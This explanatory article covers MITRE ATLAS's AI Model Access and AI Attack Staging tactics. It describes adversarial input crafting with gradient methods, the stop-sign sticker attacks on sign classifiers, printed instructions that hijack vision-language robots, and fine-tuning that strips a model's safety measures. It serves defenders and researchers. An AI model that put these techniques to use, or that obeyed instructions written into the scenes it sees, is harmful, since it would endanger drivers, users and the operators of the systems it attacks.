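# AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging: the two MITRE ATLAS tactics without a counterpart in ATT&CK

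## What ATLAS is and where the two tactics sit in it

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is a public catalogue of the ways people attack AI systems. The MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, publishes it. According to MITRE (2023), the entries come from observed attacks and from realistic demonstrations by red teams, groups that look for a system's weak points by attacking it with the owner's permission. Security staff use ATLAS to assess threats, plan exercises and describe incidents in terms other organisations will recognise.

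MITRE based ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how intruders behave inside ordinary computer networks, and intends the two to complement each other. ATLAS began in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix and got its own website in June 2021. Both catalogues are matrices whose columns, called tactics, represent an attacker's goals. Of the 16 tactics in ATLAS, 14 have a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access, which covers ways of reaching a model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparing an attack tailored to that model.

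### Models, training and inference

A model here is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. For example, a model might turn a photograph into the word "cat", a program file into a score for how likely it is to be malware, or a question into a passage of text. In the notation y = f(x; θ), x is the input, y is the output, and θ is the set of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what the function does. The number of parameters can range from a few thousand in a small spam filter to many billions in a large language model.

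In training, a program sets the parameters θ automatically. It runs the model on a large set of examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), measures the error L on each one, and adjusts θ to make the total Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) as small as it can. Inference is the later use of the model on new inputs, with θ fixed. Companies often sell inference through an API, a programming interface that lets a customer's software send inputs and receive outputs while the parameters stay on the company's servers.

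An attacker who alters x at inference produces an adversarial input. Altering the training examples, or θ itself, is poisoning. An attacker can also collect many pairs of x and y and use them to train an imitation of f. Some of these attacks require no break-in. A person can send altered inputs through an ordinary paid account or by putting a printed sticker in front of a camera. Such acts don't fit naturally in a catalogue of network intrusions, which partly explains the two extra columns.

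### Tactics, techniques and the evidence behind them

MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* on ATT&CK define a tactic as the "why" of an action and a technique as the "how". For example, an intruder who wants passwords (the tactic Credential Access) may dump them from a computer's operating system (a technique). A sub-technique is a more specific technique, such as dumping them from one Windows store of secrets.

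Because the tactic records a purpose, the same act can appear in two columns under two names. In the ATLAS data file of July 2026, MITRE (2026) describes Train Proxy via Replication as repeatedly querying a model and training a copy on its answers, and it describes Extract AI Model in almost the same words. MITRE files the first under AI Attack Staging, because the attacker wants a copy to practise on, and the second under Exfiltration, the column for theft, because the attacker wants the copy for its own sake. A single technique can also belong to several columns. Evade AI Model, the use of an input that a model misreads, sits in Initial Access, Defense Evasion and Impact. This fits the design paper for the older catalogue, *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), which treats tactics as "tags" on a technique.

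Mitigations are security concepts and kinds of technology that can keep an attack from succeeding. A case study describes one attack or demonstration as a series of steps, with a technique assigned to each. MITRE cites an early case in which an attack on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system caused losses of more than $77 million.

ATT&CK draws mainly on public reports of real intrusions. ATLAS also includes laboratory results, so readers need to know how much evidence supports each entry. In September 2025 MITRE added a maturity label to show this, defined in its *Updates* (2025). "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" means that it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system. "Realized" means that a threat actor has used it in a real incident. The website now has a filter that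 sorts the matrix by these labels. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) presents the filter as a way to tell emerging threats from mature ones.

The labels reflect the strength of the evidence, not the level of danger, and a technique can have a stronger label than most of its sub-techniques. Craft Adversarial Data is labelled "realized", but only one of its five sub-techniques is: Manual Modification, in which the attacker changes an input by hand through trial and error. The optimisation methods common in the research literature are all labelled "demonstrated". Manipulate AI Model is also labelled "realized", but its only sub-technique with a real incident behind it is Embed Malware, which hides ordinary malicious code in a model file. For both techniques, the real-world evidence comes from the methods that draw least on machine-learning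 research.

### The sixteen columns

Version 2026.07 of MITRE's data file numbers the tactics by position from left to right. The last column of the table shows the ATT&CK tactic an entry refers to.

| Position | ATLAS tactic | What the adversary wants | ATT&CK reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reconnaissance | Information for planning | TA0043 |
| 2 | Resource Development | Tools, accounts, data and infrastructure | TA0042 |
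| 3 | Initial Access | A first foothold in the system | TA0001 |
| 4 | **AI Model Access** | Some level of access to a model | none |
| 5 | Execution | To run malicious code | TA0002 |
| 6 | Persistence | To keep the foothold | TA0003 |
| 7 | Privilege Escalation | Higher permissions | TA0004 |
| 8 | Defense Evasion | To avoid detection | TA0005 |
| 9 | Credential Access | Account names and passwords | TA0006 |
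| 10 | Discovery | Knowledge of the environment | TA0007 |
| 11 | Lateral Movement | Control of further systems | TA0008 |
| 12 | Collection | AI artifacts and related data | TA0009 |
| 13 | **AI Attack Staging** | An attack tailored to the target | none |
| 14 | Command and Control | Communication with compromised systems | TA0011 |
| 15 | Exfiltration | To take data out | TA0010 |
| 16 | Impact | To manipulate, disrupt or destroy | TA0040 |

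Readers who use both catalogues can confuse the tactic IDs. AML.TA0001 in ATLAS is AI Attack Staging, while TA0001 in ATT&CK is Initial Access.

AI Model Access holds four techniques and no sub-techniques. AI Attack Staging holds six techniques, three of which divide further.

| Tactic | Technique | What the adversary does |
|---|---|---|
| AI Model Access | AI Model Inference API Access (AML.T0040) | Sends inputs through a programming interface and reads the outputs |
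| AI Model Access | Physical Environment Access (AML.T0041) | Changes the real scene from which a model's data comes |
| AI Model Access | Full AI Model Access (AML.T0044) | Obtains the architecture, the parameters and the list of possible outputs |
| AI Model Access | AI-Enabled Product or Service (AML.T0047) | Reaches a model indirectly, by using a product that contains it |
| AI Attack Staging | Create Proxy AI Model (AML.T0005) | Trains or obtains a stand-in for the target (3 sub-techniques) |
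| AI Attack Staging | Manipulate AI Model (AML.T0018) | Changes a model's weights, structure or bundled code (4 sub-techniques) |
| AI Attack Staging | Verify Attack (AML.T0042) | Checks that the attack works, on the target or on an offline copy |
| AI Attack Staging | Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043) | Alters an input to produce a chosen effect (5 sub-techniques) |
| AI Attack Staging | Generate Deepfakes (AML.T0088) | Synthesises images, audio or video that pass for authentic |
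| AI Attack Staging | Generate Malicious Commands (AML.T0102) | Uses a language model to write commands for an attack |

Training Data Poisoning is surprisingly absent from this list. MITRE's definition of AI Attack Staging includes "poisoning the target model" among its typical techniques, but MITRE lists Training Data Poisoning under Persistence alone. Only Manipulate AI Model, which covers altering a model itself, appears under both tactics.

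The two tactics are the oldest in the file, with a creation date of 13 May 2021. *June 2021* (2021), MITRE's notes to the first release, counts 16 tactics, 14 of them imported from ATT&CK. The borrowed tactics have later creation dates, which suggests that MITRE replaced the imports, a few at a time, with versions written for AI systems. ATLAS had 15 tactics in September 2025 and returned to 16 that autumn, when MITRE added Lateral Movement.

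Until 2025 the two tactics were called ML Model Access and ML Attack Staging, where ML stands for machine learning. MITRE most likely changed "ML" to "AI" in April 2025. Eleven of the 16 tactics, including AI Attack Staging, have a modification date of 9 April 2025, and a copy of the data kept by MISP, an open-source project for sharing threat information, still had the ML names after MITRE's March additions. The identifiers did not change, so older reports are still easy to match to the current tactics.

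MITRE moved ATLAS to monthly releases in 2026, and individual entries can change from month to month. The list of tactics has been more stable. EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026), a training company's guide from August, still lists 16. Most of the growth has been outside the two AI-specific tactics. When MITRE added a group of techniques against AI agents (systems that act through software tools as well as producing text) in September 2025, it filed them under tactics borrowed from ATT&CK, such as Persistence, Discovery and Credential Access, and added none to the two AI-specific tactics.

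### What "without a counterpart" means

In the ATLAS data file, 14 tactics have a field that links them to an ATT&CK tactic. AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging lack this field. They are "without a counterpart" in the sense that ATT&CK has no tactic with the same purpose. ATT&CK does cover some acts that resemble those in the two tactics, though the resemblance is closer for one than for the other.

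The ATT&CK tactic closest to AI Model Access is Initial Access, in which the adversary seeks a foothold inside a system. An attacker with an API account does not need one. MITRE describes inference API access as "legitimate access", and a customer who sends ten thousand carefully chosen images to a classifier has not broken into the system. Access through the physical environment resembles an intrusion even less, since the attacker may never touch the victim's computers. Full AI Model Access is less new, because an attacker may gain it by stealing a file, and ATT&CK has long had tactics that cover finding, collecting and removing files.

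Two techniques in ATT&CK's Resource Development tactic are close to AI Attack Staging. In Stage Capabilities (T1608), attackers upload or install tools where an operation will need them, for example malware on a web server from which a victim will download it. "Staging" there refers to where a tool is placed, whereas in ATLAS it refers to fitting an attack to its target. Develop Capabilities (T1587), in which attackers build their own tools, is closer. ATLAS has its own version of that technique, which references T1587 and has a sub-technique, Adversarial AI Attacks, that extends to attacks custom-made for the victim's model. It is hard to say where that sub-technique ends and the staging technique Craft Adversarial Data begins. MITRE's definition of AI Attack Staging offers one criterion, that the adversary draws on "knowledge of and access to the target system". By that criterion, writing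 a general program that generates adversarial images would be development, and running it against a copy of one company's classifier would be staging.

AI can be either the target of an attack or the attacker's tool, and MITRE has moved quickly to cover AI as a tool in ATT&CK. An entry that predates the 2026 releases covers adversaries who obtain generative AI to help with research, scripts and social engineering. Version 19, released in April 2026, added Query Public AI Services (T1682) and Generate Content (T1683), according to *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (Positive Technologies, 2026). Positive Technologies, a security company, says MITRE focuses on behaviour because AI makes attacks faster and cheaper but doesn't change the underlying actions. On that view, ATT&CK has little need for a new tactic. The AI company Anthropic sees a shortcoming in how ATT&CK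 covers AI as a tool. By its account, an espionage campaign it disrupted in November 2025 was distinctive because the attackers used an AI agent to orchestrate their techniques, not because of how many techniques they used.

Generate Content narrows the gap slightly because it overlaps with Generate Deepfakes and Generate Malicious Commands. Those two entries fit awkwardly in AI Attack Staging. A deepfake may be used to fool a face-recognition model, but a generated command can be used in an attack that doesn't target an AI system. Generate Content doesn't overlap with proxy models, adversarial inputs or altered parameters.

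Version 20 of ATT&CK, dated 13 October 2026, added more of what MITRE's *Updates* (2026) call "AI-focused and AI-enabled" techniques to the Enterprise matrix, which covers office and cloud networks. The number of Enterprise techniques rose from 222 to 227, but the number of tactics stayed at 15, so MITRE placed the AI techniques under existing tactics. The fifteenth tactic is unrelated to AI models. It arose in version 19, when MITRE split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, which ATLAS has not done.

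### The kill chain and the order of the columns

The practice of describing an attack as a series of steps owes much to *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns and Intrusion Kill Chains* (2011), a paper by Eric Hutchins, Michael Cloppert and Rohan Amin of the defence company Lockheed Martin. The paper divides an intrusion into seven phases. The attacker studies the victim (reconnaissance), packs malicious code into a file the victim is likely to open (weaponization), sends the file (delivery), triggers the code (exploitation), installs a lasting means of entry (installation), opens a channel to the compromised machine (command and control), and finally takes or destroys the target of the attack (actions on objectives).

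The phases form a chain because an attacker has to complete every one, so a defender who breaks any phase stops the attempt. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin listed the actions a defender can take at each phase, including detecting, denying and disrupting. They also advised defenders who catch an intrusion late to reconstruct its earlier phases, because attackers reuse their methods and the defender can then block the next attempt at an earlier phase.

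Weaponization is the kill chain's version of AI Attack Staging. Both cover preparation on the attacker's own machines, largely out of the defender's sight. Weaponization is the second of the kill chain's seven phases, before the attacker has sent the victim anything, while AI Attack Staging is the thirteenth of ATLAS's 16 tactics, after the attacker has entered the network, moved through it and collected data. The ATLAS position suits an intruder who steals training data or a model and uses it to build an attack, which MITRE's description of Collection mentions. It suits an outsider with an API account much less well, because such an attacker may not need any of the eight tactics between AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging.

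MITRE describes the ATT&CK tactics, the columns of its matrix, as "unordered" and notes that they need not all occur in a single intrusion. It contrasts them with the ordered phases of the Lockheed Martin model. Because MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, the natural reading is that the ATLAS tactics are unordered too. MITRE's definition of AI Model Access supports this reading, since it allows for an adversary using different levels of access throughout an attack, from staging to impact.

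The presentation, however, encourages people to read the matrix as a timeline. According to AttackIQ's *Mapping the Minds of Your Cyber Adversaries*, ATT&CK's column order comes from an attack lifecycle that MITRE modelled on the kill chain. In the ATLAS data file, the relation that gives each tactic its position is called "sequences". A copy of the data at CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, stores each technique's tactic in a field called "kill_chain". A writer for SC Media, a trade publication, describes ATT&CK's columns as the natural stages of an attack from left to right, generally in the order in which they would occur.

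### Three tests of the matrix

A matrix that looks like a kill chain but doesn't require steps to occur in order may still describe attacks well. How well depends on what the reader uses it for, and three tests distinguish the possible uses.

The test of order is whether someone who knows only the matrix could work out which steps must come before others. Some attacks on models have strict dependencies. For example, an attacker can't train a proxy on a target's answers without first having query access. But an attacker who finds the production model in a public repository can start crafting adversarial inputs at once. In the data file, the relations that build the matrix link techniques to tactics, sub-techniques to techniques and tactics to positions, but none shows that one technique depends on another. MITRE puts that information in the written descriptions, so an analyst can't find it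 from the matrix columns alone.

The test of purpose is whether a technique's column explains why an attacker would take that step. MITRE uses tactics to explain purpose, so failing this test matters more than failing the test of order. In principle, the matrix does well here because it puts Train Proxy via Replication and Extract AI Model in separate columns. In practice, a defender who sees a stream of queries cannot tell whether the sender wants to rehearse an attack or steal a product, and has to guess which column applies.

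The test of intervention is whether the structure shows where a defender could notice or stop the attack. The kill chain sets a high standard here, since Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin drew up its phases alongside the defender's options. MITRE acknowledges that some AI Attack Staging techniques can take place offline and are "thus difficult to mitigate". Applying the test means asking what trace each technique would leave in something the defender controls, such as a query log, a camera feed or a training set, and whether blocking it there would end the attack or only make the attacker take another route.

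## Four ways of gaining access to a model

The four techniques under AI Model Access differ in what an adversary can send to a model and what they get back. A customer with an API account can send almost any input and gets an answer every time. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign controls a small part of one picture and may never learn how the model classified it. MITRE labels access through an API or a product "realized", but physical access and full access only "demonstrated".

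### Inference API access

In AI Model Inference API Access (AML.T0040), the adversary sends an input x and a server returns some part of what the model computes. A classifier with K possible answers computes a probability for each one, p₁(x), …, p_K(x), and these add up to 1. A language model does the same for the next token (a word or part of a word), given the tokens so far. The provider decides how much of this a customer sees. If A(x) is what the API returns, the common choices are:

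| Output | A(x) | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The k for which p_k(x) is largest | Which answer won |
| Score vector | (p₁(x), …, p_K(x)) | How close the other answers came |
| Log-probabilities | log p(w given w₁, …, w_t), for some or all next tokens w | How likely the model finds each continuation, including very unlikely ones |

Suppose a malware detector blocks any file whose probability of being malware is above 0.5. Files at 0.51 and 0.99 both get the label "malware". An adversary who sees only labels and lowers the second file's probability to 0.90 gets the same label again, and can't tell that the change helped. The adversary has to find the decision boundary, where the label changes, and work along it.

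Scores make the search much easier, because the adversary can keep every change that lowers the number. They can also estimate how strongly each part of the input affects the result:

∂p_k/∂x_i ≈ [p_k(x + h·e_i) − p_k(x − h·e_i)] / 2h

Here h is a small step and e_i means only the i-th number in the input changes. These slopes form the gradient, the direction in which the score changes fastest. Practical attacks use fewer queries than this one-number-at-a-time method, but many use the same idea. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, separates "score-based" from "decision-based" attacks in AI 100-2, its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Adversaries can also reconstruct training data from the confidence scores an API returns, according to MITRE's entry on model inversion.

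Log-probabilities contain the same information as probabilities but make very small values easier to distinguish. Probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.00001 both round to 0.00, while their natural logarithms are −9.2 and −11.5. The log-probability of a passage is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, Σ log p(w_t given w₁, …, w_{t−1}). An adversary who can see these values can measure how predictable a passage is to the model, and an unusually predictable passage may have been in the training data. Researchers have also used API features of this kind to recover some of a model's parameters.

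Query access also varies in the inputs it accepts. NIST mentions services that let the customer set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, or add a bias for or against particular tokens.

MITRE lists three uses for API access: gathering information (such as the model's family or its list of possible answers), staging an attack by testing an input before using it, and delivering the finished attack. MITRE adds that many applications run on the same few large models and so share those models' weaknesses. An adversary can look for a weakness through their own account with the model's provider and then use it against another company's application, without that company being able to see the earlier testing.

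### A model inside a product

In AI-Enabled Product or Service (AML.T0047), the adversary uses a product that contains a model. The input must be something the product accepts, such as an email or a selfie, and the response is the product's next action. For an input x, the adversary sees d(f(c(x))), where c is the product's processing of the input, f is the model, and d is the rule that turns the model's output into an action. The adversary may know neither c nor d. This makes a failed attempt hard to interpret, because a filter may have stopped the input before it reached the model.

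A yes-or-no answer from a model can still be enough for fraud. NIST describes attacks on ID.me, a face-recognition service that several American state agencies used to check the identity of people claiming unemployment benefits. In the second half of 2020, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes, or images and videos of other people. Federal prosecutors later described a man who got fake driver's licences past the service while wearing various wigs, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. These attacks did not require scores or any knowledge of the model's design.

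Products sometimes reveal more than their makers intend. MITRE notes that details of a model or its outputs may appear in logs or metadata. For example, if a mail filter writes its spam score into a hidden header, any recipient can look up the score, even though the inbox doesn't display it. An adversary who reads the header learns the score as well as the label, but still has the same kind of access in ATLAS.

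### The physical environment

In Physical Environment Access (AML.T0041), the adversary changes the scene from which a camera, microphone or other sensor collects data. The adversary doesn't control the distance, angle or light, so the change has to work under many conditions. The adversary often sees no output from the model. MITRE suggests that the adversary can get around this by checking the attack digitally before carrying it out physically.

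The best-known experiments are on road signs. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed stickers and posters that made a classifier misread a real sign. They had full knowledge of the model and searched for the alteration δ that minimised

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[J(f(x_v + T_v(M·δ)), y*)]

The mask M confines the alteration to chosen areas of the sign, such as patches shaped like graffiti, and the first term keeps it small. NPS penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. J measures how far the model's answer is from y*, the wrong answer the adversary wants. E averages J over pictures x_v of the sign under different conditions v, and T_v turns and scales the alteration to match each picture. The averaging makes one set of stickers work from many positions.

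Eykholt and colleagues trained two classifiers, LISA-CNN on American signs and GTSRB-CNN on German signs, with American stop signs in place of the German ones. In stationary tests, they photographed each altered sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. In drive-by tests, they filmed the sign from a car that started about 250 feet away and travelled at up to 20 mph. They then classified every tenth frame.

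| Alteration | Classifier | Wrong answer sought | Stationary success | Drive-by success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Abstract stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Graffiti-style stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 66.7% | not reported |
| Poster over a right-turn sign | LISA-CNN | Stop | 73.3% | not reported |
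| Abstract stickers on a stop sign | GTSRB-CNN | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

The stationary rate of 80% means 12 successes in 15 positions. The larger limitation is that the researchers cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled it, whereas a car has to find the sign before it can classify it. When they cropped less exactly, the abstract stickers produced the chosen wrong answer 70% of the time on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The experiment also did not show whether the attack would work on a model whose parameters the adversary doesn't know.

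Seven years later, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested this attack and two others on four current car models from popular brands (*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, 2024). They built the altered signs using public models, without inside knowledge of the cars. Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public model, 28 failed in every run. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar models. The Eykholt attack worked in all three runs on one car's stop-sign recognition, but only when the team built the sign with one particular public model of the two it used.

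Wang and colleagues found a likely reason for many of the failures. Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had driven past its position, for up to a minute in the tests. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it, while one that fakes a sign has to succeed only once. If q is the chance of success at each of n independent moments, hiding works with probability qⁿ and faking with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With ten moments, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment succeeds overall 35% of the time, while a faking attack that works 10% of the time at each moment succeeds 65% of the time. Successive camera frames aren't independent, so these figures show only the direction of the effect.

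Faking signs has worked well on recent cars. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to design patterns that look like street art or logos but that a recognition system classifies as traffic signs. They drove two commercial cars past the patterns ten times in each arrangement, moving the car between runs to clear its memory. In 97% of runs, the dashboard or central screen showed a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing sign that wasn't there. In a survey of 121 people, only 21% thought the patterns showed a real sign.

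One study tried to hide signs and the other to fake them, so the rise from 6.67% to 97% doesn't measure progress. Ma and colleagues also counted what appeared on the screen, not whether the car braked. Their evidence on braking comes from a simulator, where the car stopped for a fake stop sign in all ten trials. Still, the results weaken the view that physical attacks work only on laboratory models.

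An adversary can also get feedback from the physical world. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an attack in which a car drives ahead of the victim and displays patterns on a screen, changing them as it tracks the victim's movements. In simulation, the attack led the victim to the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes.

Models that process images and text together have made some physical attacks much simpler, because the adversary can write an instruction on a sign. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports success rates above 80% in real-world tests, though text has to be larger to work from further away. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested 20 such texts on robots that sort objects. Blanking out all text before the image reached the model stopped every attack, but a robot defended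 this way presumably can't read useful labels either. These attacks don't need the optimisation that Eykholt's team used, but ATLAS puts both kinds under the same entry.

### Full access

With Full AI Model Access (AML.T0044), the adversary can run the model on their own machine, so what they do with it doesn't appear in the victim's logs. They can send it any number of inputs, read every intermediate value and calculate the gradient exactly instead of estimating it from queries.

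*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes many black-box attacks as indirect or inefficient versions of white-box ones. The paper is about auditors, but adversaries can use the same methods. The advantage of full access is clearest for images, where each pixel can change by a tiny amount. Text changes only in whole tokens, which makes gradients harder to use, and the paper acknowledges that some black-box methods are competitive with white-box ones against language models.

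The term "white-box" varies between sources. MITRE uses it to mean knowing the model's architecture, parameters and possible answers. Casper and colleagues include the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples). NIST's definition for predictive models also requires knowledge of the training data. If a model's makers publish its parameters but not its training data, someone who downloads it has white-box access by MITRE's definition and "gray-box" access by NIST's.

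### Access without a break-in

Most ATLAS techniques describe something an adversary does at a particular time, such as running code or copying a file. Access is closer to an ongoing condition. An adversary can open an API account in a few minutes and may use it for months, first to learn about the model and later to attack it. The matrix sensibly places access before AI Attack Staging, which depends on it, but access can continue through the later steps.

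This also limits how defenders can use the category. Since anyone may open an account, a company that sells access to a model has to look for misuse in what customers send. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive measures, links attacks to defences through "artifacts", the digital objects that both involve. Its pages on *AI Model Inference API Access*, *AI-Enabled Product or Service* and *Full AI Model Access* don't list any artifacts yet.

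MITRE lists two of the easiest ways to gain access under Resource Development instead of AI Model Access. The first is downloading an open-weight model, which is one whose parameters anyone can download (Models, AML.T0002.001). If a company runs such a model unchanged, an adversary who downloads it has full access to the target without touching the company's computers. The second is buying inference API access from a business that resells commercial AI services (AI Service Proxies, AML.T0008.005, added in March 2026). These resellers spread requests over many accounts and cloud platforms, which makes misuse hard to detect. Some of the accounts are stolen.

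One reason for this filing is that a public model isn't necessarily the target. Many companies fine-tune an open model on private data before using it, so an adversary who has the open model has only a model similar to the target, which is useful as a proxy but doesn't give full access. Buying from a reseller resembles renting a server. But MITRE lets a technique belong to several tactics, so it could also list both entries under AI Model Access. An analyst who reads only that column now may think that adversaries gain full access mainly through theft.

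### Other ways to divide access

NIST sorts attacks by what the adversary can control. For predictive models, such as classifiers, it lists six capabilities:

- control of some of the training data
- control of the model's parameters
- control of the test data, meaning the inputs to the finished model
- control of the labels on training examples, which NIST calls "label limit" because some attacks have to do without it
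- control of the source code
- query access

For generative models, NIST lists four adversary capabilities. Training data control, model control and query access also appear in its list for predictive models. The new one is resource control, the ability to change documents or web pages that the model reads while in use. NIST treats the adversary's knowledge of the system separately.

Casper and colleagues sort access by how much of the system a person can see or work with. Black-box access allows only queries. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as probabilities, and white-box access exposes the whole model. They also define "de facto white-box" access, in which a person can run any process on the model through an interface but can't copy its parameters. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how developers built and deployed the system, including code, documentation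 and training data.

The three schemes put the same situations in different places:

| What the adversary has | ATLAS | NIST | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| An API that returns labels | Inference API access | Query access | Black-box |
| An API that returns probabilities | Inference API access | Query access | Grey-box |
| An API for fine-tuning | No separate entry | Model control | A limited form of de facto white-box |
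| Downloaded parameters | Models, under Resource Development | Model control | White-box |
| A sticker on a road sign | Physical environment access | Test data control | Not covered |
| The power to alter training data | Not an access technique | Training data control | Not covered |

Fine-tuning is the most serious omission from ATLAS's access list. The customer sends a set of examples, and the provider trains the model on them and lets the customer query the result. The customer never sees the parameters but has changed them from θ to a new θ′. According to Casper and colleagues, several studies found that training on a small number of harmful examples could almost entirely undo a language model's safety measures. NIST counts public fine-tuning services as a form of model control for this reason. ATLAS has a staging technique for altering a model, Manipulate AI Model, but no access technique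 that distinguishes a customer who can alter the model from one who can only query it.

ATLAS also has no entry for the kind of output an API returns, and the other schemes disagree on whether it changes the level of access. NIST counts both labels and scores as query access and distinguishes them only later, when it classifies attacks. Casper and colleagues class access to probabilities as more than black-box access. The 2024 auditing paper *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* similarly separates log-probability access from black-box access, which it treats as the weakest form of access to a trained model.

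### The case for a short list

A security team can go through ATLAS's four entries in one meeting. It needs to establish whether the company offers an API, which of its products contain a model, whether outsiders can change what its cameras and microphones pick up, and who can copy the parameters. By contrast, Casper and colleagues set 15 evaluation techniques against five levels of access, which suits someone negotiating an audit better than someone dealing with an incident.

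A short list also fits what defenders can find out. After an attack, a company can often tell from its records that the adversary used the API, but usually not whether they also knew the architecture or had seen some of the training data. A scheme based on the adversary's knowledge would leave many incident reports with blanks or guesses.

That argument doesn't apply to output types or fine-tuning. A provider chooses what its API returns and whether customers can fine-tune, so it knows both. These choices affect which attacks are practical and are among the few conditions of access that a defender can change in advance. MITRE could record them as sub-techniques of inference API access, which currently has none, without adding to the four top-level entries.

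## Crafting and testing adversarial inputs

An adversary with access to a model can search for an input that the model gets wrong. MITRE lists this under AI Attack Staging as Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043). The altered input may make the model misclassify an object, overlook it, or use as much energy as possible. Adversaries usually keep the change small or confine it to one area so that the input still looks unaltered to people, although MITRE notes that this doesn't matter for every attack. MITRE lists checking that the input works as a separate technique, Verify Attack (AML.T0042).

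### The optimisation problem

Training adjusts a model's parameters θ to make its errors small. An attack leaves θ alone and adjusts the input to make the error large. For an input x with the correct answer y, the adversary looks for the change δ that solves

maximise L(f(x + δ; θ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

The limit ε is the most that any number in the input may change. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers often write ε as a fraction. A limit of 8/255 means that no colour value may change by more than eight levels.

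An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the adversary picks a particular wrong answer y* and minimises L(f(x + δ; θ), y*) instead. This is harder because far fewer altered images produce one chosen answer than produce any wrong answer. Some researchers reverse the problem and look for the smallest δ that changes the model's answer.

Researchers use ε as a rough stand-in for what a person would overlook. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change many of its values by far more than 8/255, and nobody would notice. A fixed ε still lets researchers compare attacks and defences on equal terms.

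### A worked example

A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds the results. Suppose it has the weights (0.5, −0.3, 0.8, −0.4) and outputs "yes" when the total is above zero. An input whose four features all equal 0.5 has a total of 0.25 − 0.15 + 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.3, so the output is "yes".

To lower the score as much as possible, the adversary reduces the features with positive weights and raises those with negative weights. Moving feature i by ε in this way lowers the score by |wᵢ|ε. Moving all four lowers it by (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.4)ε = 2.0ε. The new score is 0.3 − 2.0ε, which falls below zero once ε exceeds 0.15. With ε = 0.16, the figures are:

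| Feature | Weight | Original value | Altered value | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.34 | −0.080 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.66 | −0.048 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.34 | −0.128 |
| 4 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.66 | −0.064 |

The effects add up to −0.32, so the score drops to −0.02 and the answer becomes "no". An adversary who changed only the third feature, which has the largest weight, would have to move it by more than 0.375 to get the same result.

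### Why small changes add up

An image has many thousands of features, so an adversary can move a model's score by changing each one only slightly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed that if a linear model has n weights with an average size of m, and each feature can change by at most ε, an adversary can move the score by εmn. The total effect grows with n even though ε stays the same.

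For example, a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and the adversary moves each number by a single level out of 255, the score moves by 5.9. Random noise of the same strength typically has an effect 388 times smaller (εm√n, or about 0.015), because the increases and decreases nearly cancel out. An adversarial change therefore looks like faint noise to a person but has a large effect on the model. The argument assumes that weights stay reasonably large in bigger models. If m shrank in proportion to 1/n, the total effect wouldn't grow.

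Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers make neural networks behave almost linearly because this makes them easier to train. They tested the idea on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. People can still read digits altered this much. A linear classifier's error rate in telling 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% on the altered digits, and a neural network trained on all ten digits got 89.4% wrong. Training that kind of network on digits with random noise barely helped. It still got 86.2% of the altered digits wrong in one version of the experiment and 90.4% in another.

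### One step or many

Goodfellow and colleagues produced these altered digits with the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL shows how the error changes as each number in the input changes. The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, so every number moves by the full ε. The method needs just one gradient calculation. For the linear classifier above, it gives exactly the altered values in the table.

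In a neural network, the gradient changes as the input moves, so a direction that raises the error at first may lower it further along. The method does not account for this. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) notes that it was designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest change that works.

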